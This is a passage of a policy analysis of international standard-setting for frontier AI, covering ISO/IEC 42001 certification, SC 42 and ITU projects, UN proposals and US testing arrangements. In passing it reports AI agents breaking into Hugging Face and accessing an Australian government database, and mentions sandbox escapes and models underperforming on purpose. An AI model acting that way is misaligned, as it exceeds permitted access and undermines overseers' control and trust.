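Governments make the final decisions at ITU, which might make it the better place to decide how much risk is acceptable. But Roberts and Ziosi found that ITU's AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in communications networks, so its experience is in a different area.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001. It first decides which of its activities the standard's management system will cover. Its managers then adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set criteria for acceptable risk. They assess their AI systems against those criteria and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and what to tell users. The organisation picks the controls it needs to address its risks and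 justifies in writing any it leaves out. It then monitors the results, audits itself and corrects any problems.

Suppose a developer finds that its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it has to record the risk, make somebody responsible for it, choose a remedy such as a filter, and check whether the filter works. The standard doesn't specify how hard testers must try to get past the filter or how much help with a virus is too much, so two developers could both conform and still reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

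ISO writes the standard, but private certification bodies audit companies against it. An auditor usually reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify against 42001. National accreditation services check whether certification bodies meet such requirements. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the British service accredited BSI, the first body it had authorised to issue 42001 certificates.

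CEPA reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI all hold certificates, but that some of these cover only parts of a company's AI operations. A buyer therefore needs to check a certificate's scope before relying on it.

OpenAI's certificate shows how little such a document can reveal about a model. In February 2026 OpenAI's head of AI standards, Esther Tetruashvily, told a panel in India that the company had just obtained the certificate, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The auditors had checked the company's procedures and not its models, so the break-in doesn't prove that they made a mistake.

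Certifying each model would give buyers more information, but developers update models so often that a certificate could be out of date within weeks. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees preferred to certify organisations for this reason. An organisation's certificate doesn't depend on a particular model, so it stays valid when a new one comes out, but it gives buyers little information about any of the organisation's models.

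The audit still has some value, because a developer without any process for handling risk would fail it. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia told CEPA that standards gave his company a structure for managing risk, data security and privacy.

### Work on frontier models and agents

SC 42 has begun revising its standards for newer systems. In October 2023 it decided to add generative AI to its vocabulary standard and its framework for machine learning (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, 2024). In April 2024 it allotted 36 months to the vocabulary amendment and set publication for October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 resolutions, 2024). Andrew Potter, who follows the committee for archivists, writes that work on the two documents also covers the meaning of "agentic AI". He also lists a draft standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, that has reached the national ballot.

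SC 42 has already published a document on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers how people or other systems can take control of an automated AI system. It is relevant to loss of control, but the committee agreed to put the project to a vote in April 2021, when hardly anyone was using language models as agents.

The project closest to frontier testing is ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposal for how to benchmark and red-team generative AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for testing such systems, intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If it succeeds, it could make competent teams less likely to publish contradictory results for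 the same model. The project is at an early stage, though, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists it as a technical specification. ISO uses that format when experts don't yet agree enough for a full standard, and only the committee's participating members vote on it.

ITU's security group, Study Group 17, has started work on AI agents. In December 2025 it notified SC 42 that it was beginning a document on the "Landscape of Trust Framework for Agentic AI" (ITU, *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI*, 2025). It also planned a workshop for spring 2026 on digital identity, including the identity of agents (ITU, *AI Standards for Global Impact*). Identity suits ITU because a company needs to know whose agent is contacting its system, much as telephone networks need to agree on numbers.

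No publicly known project at SC 42 or ITU would set a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons, or a threshold above which a developer must not release a model. ISO's list of organisations in formal liaison with SC 42 includes the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. It does not include any safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Their staff can still take part through a national body, but the committee has no direct link to the organisations that test frontier models most closely.

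### Coordination among the three bodies

ISO, the IEC and ITU coordinate through a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation. Its joint project on AI and multimedia authenticity looks at how people can tell whether a picture or recording is genuine. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the project has mapped existing standards, identified gaps and written guidance for regulators. For routine coordination, ISO (2026) circulates a monthly list with links to new proposals at all three bodies, so that a committee can notice when another is proposing similar work.

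In July 2025 the ITU, ISO and IEC launched the AI Standards Exchange Database at a summit in Geneva. It combines their texts with those of IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical rules. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* gives its size at launch as more than 700 standards and technical reports. The database makes standards easier to find, but developers still have to work out which of several overlapping texts to follow.

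The three bodies also hold summits on AI standards. They held the first in New Delhi in October 2024 and the second in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, where South Korea's standards agency was the host. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries, and Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) adds that the organisers had invited the audience personally. In the Seoul Statement, ISO, the IEC and ITU made four commitments:

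- to take account of social as well as technical matters when they write standards;
- to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other;
- to build a more inclusive community around AI standards;
- to work with companies and governments on training and capacity.

These aims are sensible for bodies that developed through work on standards for things like plugs and telephone lines. None of the aims commits the three bodies to writing a particular standard by a particular date, and none is specifically about frontier models.

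### The argument for an international default

The best argument for ISO and the IEC is that the United States and China already work together there, although neither had signed the Paris Declaration and the White House rejects a global regulator. In SC 42, the two bodies' joint committee on AI, the American standards body ANSI provides the secretariat, an American is chair, and a Chinese expert has led the working group on computational approaches. Both countries were on the list of participants for the April 2026 plenary in Singapore, which the organisers expected to draw more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. Cooperation is easier because the work is technical and the standards are voluntary, so it is weak evidence that the two governments would accept a binding limit on their own developers.

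Another advantage of these bodies is that their procedures are tested. Their rules for proposals, comments and ballots existed long before the dispute over frontier AI, so no developer or government designed them to win it. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the panel in India that a formal standards body has a legitimacy that industry or government often lacks when it acts alone. He also described safety as a collective action problem. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind added that protection against the most extreme risks can be costly, so a developer that pays for it wants its rivals to pay too.

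ISO and IEC standards also have a good claim to count as international standards under WTO rules, because membership is open to national bodies around the world. But it is doubtful that those rules cover frontier models sold as a service.

Businesses generally support these bodies. The ICC calls ISO/IEC 42001 the cornerstone of AI governance standards and wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible. It argues that duplicate rules raise costs and that a shared standard helps small firms. Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm made a similar point in India, saying that large companies can design their own systems for managing risk but start-ups can't. A start-up may not have the staff to attend standards meetings, but it can still use the finished standard.

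Despite this support in policy papers, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. Companies felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and safety institutes. Developers also have less reason to adopt a safety standard than a telecoms standard. A phone has to follow the network's standards to make a call, but a model can work without meeting a safety standard, so the pressure to adopt one has to come from laws, customers or concern for reputation.

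### The trailing edge and the leading edge

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write them, use them or work at rival institutions. Their case study was fairness in large language models. Researchers have well-known ways to measure and reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants. But a language model produces open-ended text in thousands of settings, and experts have not agreed on what a fair result would look like. Countries also disagree. An American rule of thumb flags possible discrimination if one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said it would be illegal to apply that rule in Britain.

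Setting standards by consensus works badly where experts have not yet agreed, and it is slow, taking 18 to 36 months per standard. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO, the IEC and ITU should concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and general management practices. They would leave "leading-edge" matters, such as the newest methods for testing models, to safety institutes and industry consortia that can revise a document quickly. The two kinds of document could be used together. For instance, an ISO standard might set out the steps of an evaluation, and MLCommons might supply the benchmark for one of them.

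Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives and argue against both. The first is for newer organisations to replace the old ones, as the IETF largely did for internet standards. Roberts and Ziosi reject this because companies needed common internet standards for their products to connect, while safety standards need outside pressure, which the older bodies can supply through their links to governments and certifiers. The second is for ISO and the IEC to make more use of their accelerated procedures, which let an outside group submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think this would still be too slow and would give companies more chance to get a text through without proper scrutiny.

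They acknowledge that their evidence covers only fairness, which may not represent other issues. Standards for fairness are probably harder to agree on than standards for most frontier risks, because people in every country can agree that a model should not help to spread a plague. But fairness is better understood, since researchers have studied bias in algorithms for decades and the risks from cooperating agents are much newer. The argument about values therefore applies less well to frontier safety than the argument about speed does.

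Supporters of formal standards reply that frontier safety is more settled than this suggests. Meserole said in India that developers had converged on a set of good practices that should now become formal standards. He expects process standards to last even as models improve, as long as someone keeps updating the specific evaluations. Kshitij Bathla, who represented both SC 42 and the Bureau of Indian Standards, said the committee had started by defining AI, then moved on to generative AI and was now discussing agents. Lee Wan Sie of the Singapore government hoped to get work on testing methods through ISO within a year.

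The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Meserole distinguishes lasting processes from changing evaluations in nearly the same way as Roberts and Ziosi, whose argument ITU reported in its annual review. The two sides still disagree about whether test methods are ready, and ISO/IEC 42119-8 will be a useful trial. It has a good chance of succeeding if it standardises how testers design, run and report a test. If it prescribes particular attacks, developers will probably have trained their models to resist them before the standard is published.

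Several frontier questions already look settled enough for SC 42 to standardize. It could define what counts as an incident or a sandbox escape, and require every evaluation report to state the test conditions. It could also specify who in a company must approve a release and what an auditor must know, and adapt ordinary information security to protect model weights.

Other questions belong with safety institutes and specialist groups for now. They include how to detect a model that underperforms on purpose, how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, and whether a sandbox can contain a thousand agents working together. The answers may change with each new model, and some are dangerous to publish. A test whose details would help an attacker is poorly suited to a procedure that sends drafts to dozens of national bodies.

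Better tests will not settle how much risk is acceptable. Rebecca Weiss, who runs MLCommons, told the panel that a benchmark can estimate how likely a particular failure is under stated conditions, and that the user then has to decide whether this is good enough. Leaving that decision to the user works for a hospital choosing a scheduling tool, but not for the risk of an epidemic, because most of the people an epidemic would harm are not the developer's customers.

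## The case for a new standard-setter under the United Nations

Most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm will never deal with its developer, but their governments meet at the United Nations. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which proposes that UN members explore a new institution to set standards. The list Stubb published that day has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Totals vary because other leaders can still add their names.

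The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore. As of 22 September, they did not include the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, or Britain, France, Japan and India.

### What the signatories ask for

The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and to evaluations it can trust. They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states" when models reach certain levels of capability.

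This wording leaves most of the design open. The signatories want testing to be mandatory, but they address that request to companies and don't say which authority would enforce it. They name no thresholds, voting rule or budget, and don't say whether the institution's standards would bind anyone. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or merely agreeing on how to write a test report. If a developer found that its new model could guide a novice through making a virus, the institution would "convene" governments, but nothing in the text would stop the developer from releasing the model while they met.

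The vagueness probably made the call easier to sign. It also means that two signatories could support very different institutions.

### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. They write an annual report that synthesises and analyses existing research, and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

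The panel presented its first assessment in July 2026 and published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel concluded that the incident gave no guarantee that people can reliably keep such agents under control. The warning is useful, but the panel's mandate to synthesise research doesn't entitle it to demand developers' logs or test their models. Its members largely depend on what developers and evaluators publish. The United States objected even to this mandate, calling the panel and its sister forum a "significant overreach", and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

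The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting on civilian AI open to governments, companies and civil society. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,000 participants, 1,500 written submissions and representatives of 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The next will be in New York in May 2027. The Stack, a technology news site, expects it to move towards international regulation but notes that the UN has very little direct power to enforce any.

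Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay led the Geneva discussions on safe AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they write that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before May. They also want the UN to assemble a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024, and ISO standards. A government with no AI rules could start from this baseline. But because the baseline would draw on existing texts, it would contain nothing new on how to test a frontier model.

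The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch in July 2026, has more than 40 members. They include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and China's ZTE, but nobody from civil society. The American and Chinese governments are not members either. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the commission's mandate as practical, not regulatory. The commission is meant to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, and it can't make rules.

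The ITU comes closest of any UN body to setting standards for frontier models. In March 2025 it adopted Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models (broadly, general-purpose models). The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads an effort to turn the text into a working test system. But the ITU cannot make a developer submit a model. No UN office could find out for a health minister whether a new model could help somebody make a virus.

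### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on AI, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France justified the topic by arguing that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

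Of the four outside speakers who briefed the Council, Bengio made the most demanding request, which was to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Under licensing, a developer needs permission from an authority that can refuse it. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way of reporting incidents, and agreements promoting AI that is safe by design. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it, though companies often argue that competition forces them to hurry.

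Sam Altman, whose company had just asked Washington to lead on global standards, wanted common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks. He also asked for fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new weaknesses (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and wanted evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he argued the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI and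 defended open-source models as a remedy.

All four wanted better incident reporting. A UN body would most likely start there, because reporting requires only an agreed form and somewhere to send it, and so needs far less authority than licensing.

The governments disagreed more. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for international regulation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with technology leaders that preventing catastrophe could not be left to them alone. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a global framework "at an early date", while the American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed global governance.

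Writing in IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD criticised the choice of speakers. Bengio was the only outside speaker who didn't come from industry. Apart from the members' representatives, the Council heard from no women and from nobody in civil society or the Global South, although it could have invited Ressa. Several members warned the Council not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

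Unlike the rest of the UN, the Security Council can bind every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could similarly require states to make AI developers report serious incidents. But any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a resolution.

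### Singapore's convention, China's proposal and the General Assembly

Four days after the Council met, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN treat AI somewhat as it had treated climate change. He told the General Assembly that members should explore "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards" and might also need an institution to set common technical standards, The Irish Times reports.

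States build a framework convention in stages, first agreeing on a treaty that sets goals, regular meetings and a secretariat, then adding specific duties in protocols. The 1992 climate convention contained no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added limits for richer countries five years later, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. For AI, the first treaty might define a serious incident and oblige states to report one. A later protocol could specify tests for dangerous capabilities, and its members could update the tests without reopening the treaty.

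World Health Organization members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but left one of the hardest subjects, how countries share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, to an annex. No state can sign the agreement until members finish the annex, and talks have stalled, allAfrica reports. An AI convention would stall in the same way if states had to agree on the tests before anyone could join.

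China did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call, but it accepts international oversight within the UN. Fu told the Security Council that states should align their technical standards and form a "consensus-based" framework. If that means every state must agree, China could block any limit on its own developers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to promote access to AI as well as common rules. It would be separate from the UN. Governments that distrust American leadership on standards might accept it, but others would doubt that a body in Shanghai could judge Chinese models impartially.

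In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five four years earlier. Delegations are much less united on what the UN should do about it. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. The draft supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42.

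Norway voted against the draft two months after launching the call for a UN institution. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks began there. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. These countries may therefore still support a UN role, but the vote shows how easily procedure and mistrust of the sponsor can divide governments, even over a text that supports existing bodies and sets no standards. The Assembly was due to take the final vote at a plenary in December.

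A new Secretary-General will inherit the dispute. António Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years, called at his last General Assembly for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). In November he repeated the idea to the Security Council and said that states should agree on baseline standards and methods for assessing risk (An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that this makes the choice of his successor critical for AI governance.

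### The argument for a universal body

According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. National rules are poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm. A country can set conditions for companies that sell AI to its citizens, as the EU does, but an agent that escapes from a test in California can reach a computer in Canberra even if its developer sells nothing in Australia. A virus that somebody designs with a model's help can also spread to countries where the model's developer does no business. Australia therefore has an interest in how American companies test their models before release, but it has no vote on American law.

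Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the leading developers. Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, asks why the other 191 members of the UN should not have access to the same assurance. A UN report from 2024 found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives and that only seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one (UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*). The Global Dialogue has since given most of the 118 a place to speak, but not access to test results.

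Accascina argues that the UN has focused on the wrong side of AI. Its ethical principles, summits and development programmes all concern how people use the technology, which he calls the demand side. It has no presence on the supply side, where companies build, evaluate and release models. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and none runs a system for reporting incidents across borders. Meanwhile, developers and their home governments are settling these matters between themselves, and Accascina expects later decisions to extend those arrangements, not replace them. In one episode he cites, the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone and two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it again, without giving users elsewhere a say in either decision.

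He overstates his case slightly, because the ITU's benchmarking Recommendation does concern the models themselves. But he is right that publishing a test method does not let the ITU see what a laboratory finds when it runs the test.

Universal membership matters most for setting risk thresholds. How much risk of an epidemic to accept is a political question, and an epidemic could reach every country. The UN is the only place where nearly all governments have an equal vote on such a question. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and nine governments backed the Paris Declaration. Giving each state an equal vote is imperfectly democratic, since some governments were never fairly elected and the smallest represent only about ten thousand people. Still, it gives Kenya and Brazil a vote, which they don't have when the EU, the US government or the developers decide.

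These arguments could also justify giving the job to the ITU, which is already a UN agency. The September call allows for this, since it asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms. The ITU could maintain common definitions and reporting formats fairly soon, but it would be new to verification.

### Objections and replies

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted at a summit in July that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the same summit that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

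Supporters can reply that the UN doesn't always need unanimity. Under its Charter, the General Assembly can create a new body by a simple majority of those voting, but budgetary questions need a two-thirds majority. The scientific panel won 98 per cent of the votes for and against, easily enough for both. The Russian draft in November won 58 per cent, which would be enough to create a body but not to approve its budget. A body created this way could only make recommendations, and binding duties would need a treaty or a Security Council resolution.

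Another reply is that willing states can begin without the rest. Baerbock said in Geneva that countries should not wait for all 193 members before adopting safeguards. The essay in IPS Journal points out that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in 1989. But both began outside the UN with a limited group of countries, which helps explain their speed. A small founding group could also work faster on AI, but it would give up universal membership, the main reason for choosing the UN. The group could partly make up for this by letting any state join on equal terms and publishing its drafts for comment.

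The UN would find it easier to acquire expertise than to reach agreement. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", and the UN has nothing comparable to the teams that test models in London and Washington. It could borrow staff from those teams and from safety institutes in Singapore and other countries, and train officials from countries without one. It would struggle to match the salaries that developers pay, but the existing institutes have the same problem.

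Access to the models is a harder problem. Accascina thinks developers have reasons to cooperate, because an evaluation by a multilateral body would reassure customers and governments that don't trust the American or British government, and would spare companies a separate deal with each country. But the most revealing tests use a model without its usual safeguards. Developers would worry about showing such a model to staff from dozens of countries, including rivals of their home country, and their home government could use export controls to forbid it. The institution could avoid much of this risk by observing tests on the developer's premises or by relying on results from approved national institutes. If it relied on the institutes, it would have to trust them, and states without an institute would have to rely on its judgment.

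American opposition would do the most damage, since a body without access to American models would miss much of the frontier. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Accascina answers that Washington and Moscow looked equally unlikely to accept nuclear inspections in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. That precedent makes a change of mind conceivable but gives no reason to expect one soon. More encouragingly for supporters, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents, so both accept that some incidents concern other countries. A UN reporting system would extend such warnings to other countries.

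### What a minimal version would need

Accascina proposes starting with a small, permanent evaluation unit, which the UN could set up as part of its current reform programme, UN80. To work, the unit would need a narrow mandate, its own technical staff, access to evidence about models, and thresholds for when to act.

The mandate could cover a common definition of a serious incident, a register of reports, and the recognition of test methods that safety institutes or ISO committees have drafted. The unit would also call a mandatory meeting of states when a model crosses an alarm threshold, a specified level of capability. A release threshold, at which a developer must not publish the model, would be a much greater demand. The September call is only for alarm thresholds, and states are more likely to agree to attend a meeting than to let a UN body stop a product.

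A few dozen specialists would be enough to start, provided the developers neither employ nor pay them. Accascina suggests using the UN's International Computing Centre, which could supply computing and data storage but would have to hire people who know how to test models. States also have to decide whom to send. The IPS Journal essay notes that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members do roughly the same job at home, whereas few countries have an AI ministry. Countries with safety institutes could send the heads of those institutes. Poorer countries would need money to take part. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured funds for such countries to participate in the second Dialogue, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate panel.

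To give the unit access to models, the UN would invite developers to extend to it the voluntary agreements they already have with Britain and the United States. At first, the unit could observe tests and read full reports without holding a copy of any model. It would tell all member states whether a model had crossed a threshold and under what conditions it was tested, but would keep confidential any details that could help an attacker. It would also tell member states if a developer refused to take part.

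Each threshold would have to name a capability, a test and a deadline. A hypothetical one might require a meeting within seven days if a model, working alone, breaks into a specified practice network in more than half of its attempts. States would also have to decide how much evidence justifies a meeting. Suppose that the unit receives results on 20 new models a year for four dangers, which makes 80 tests, and that each test wrongly reports a crossing 2 per cent of the time. If no model has really crossed a threshold, the expected number of false alarms is

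80 × 0.02 = 1.6 a year.

If states met only after a second, independent test had confirmed the first, the number would fall to

80 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.032 a year,

or about one every thirty years. But caution has a price. If each test detects 90 per cent of real crossings, both tests together confirm only 81 per cent, so the share that never leads to a meeting nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent. Two teams that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice. States could limit the problem by having their technical officials hold a confidential call after the first positive result, and by saving the full meeting for a confirmed one.

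## The case for national standards linked by safety institutes

A UN evaluation unit would depend on national safety institutes from the start, because the institutes already have the testers and the agreements with developers. Some governments and companies conclude that the UN unit is unnecessary. They would let each country write its own rules for frontier AI and use the institutes to keep the tests compatible. A national legislature can impose fines, which ISO cannot, and voters can replace its members. A national government can also act on secret intelligence that it would never share with the other 192 UN members.

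The United States matters most to this case because its companies build most of the leading models. It has also long left standards to private organisations.

### Private committees with a seat for government

Trade associations, professional societies and specialist non-profits write most American standards. ANSI, which represents the United States at ISO, accredits these organisations but doesn't draft standards itself. Federal officials join the committees as ordinary participants, and a 1995 law requires agencies to use the resulting standards where practical instead of writing their own.

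The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department, applied this tradition to AI in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (July 2024). The plan describes the federal government as "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. NIST wrote it under an executive order that President Biden issued and Donald Trump has since revoked, but the tradition is much older than either administration.

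NIST argues that companies adopt standards they find clear, useful and neutral between countries and products, and that a committee that gets ahead of the science may produce something unhelpful or even "technically incoherent". It therefore sorted possible topics by how ready they were for standards. It considered terminology, testing methods, risk management, security and plans for responding to incidents both urgent and ready, although it noted that some parts needed more study. It judged that datasets for testing needed more scientific work first, and that interpretability, the attempt to explain why a model produces a particular output, needed much more.

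Letting the private sector lead standards committees works well when hundreds of firms make or buy a product and can check one another's claims. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so those companies could easily end up leading the committee. NIST wanted participants from many backgrounds and regions, but it could only encourage them to take part.

### CAISI and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI can tell a developer what it finds,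 but the agreements give it no power to stop a release.

In June 2026 the government added a second process, run by other agencies. Anthropic had alarmed officials in April by announcing that it would restrict its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. They had to consult NIST but didn't have to follow its advice.

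A participating developer submits its model, and the agencies measure its cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. If the model reaches a certain level, the director of the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model", as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The order says this process must not be read as a licensing scheme, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that any binding regulation would have to come from Congress.

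The administration finalized the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Secrecy keeps developers from training for the test and attackers from studying it, but other governments cannot adopt a threshold they cannot read, and companies cannot tell in advance whether their next model will qualify.

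The choice of trusted partners is open to abuse because the order, according to Mondaq, sets no criteria for it. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

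### Washington's objections to a global rule-setter

Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", The Irish Times reports. He and Trump make four arguments, which don't all support the same policy. They concern sovereignty, the American lead, China, and slow or hostile rules.

The sovereignty argument is that Americans should live under rules made by their own elected government. Trump appealed to this principle when he attacked a "globalist scheme" at the UN General Assembly. The principle is respectable, but it applies to every country. It justifies the EU's AI Act as well as American law, and it entitles any government to reject an American standard.

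Trump cited the American lead after he met Xi Jinping in September, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A lead is a good reason to keep model weights and training methods secret but a weaker reason to reject common tests, because two countries can agree on what counts as a sandbox escape without revealing how they train their models. The leading country might even want to settle standards early, while it has the most influence over them.

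Competition with China explains some of the administration's caution at home. Prairie Public reports that the White House cancelled an earlier signing of the June order, and that Trump worried the order would weaken American companies' lead over Chinese competitors. That concern is an argument against limits that only American companies observe. If Chinese companies observed the same limits, and each side could verify the other's compliance, much of the disadvantage would disappear.

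The administration also fears rules that are slow or hostile. In the June order, it promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" even by American agencies, and Washington would have less control over a global body. China's ambassador gave American officials some grounds for suspicion when he told the Security Council that exclusive technology clubs served "digital hegemony". The Irish Times read this as a criticism of Pax Silica, an American project to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. A UN body with broad powers could become another place to fight over export policy. Washington could reduce that risk by limiting the body to definitions and test methods, but it has shown no interest in doing so.

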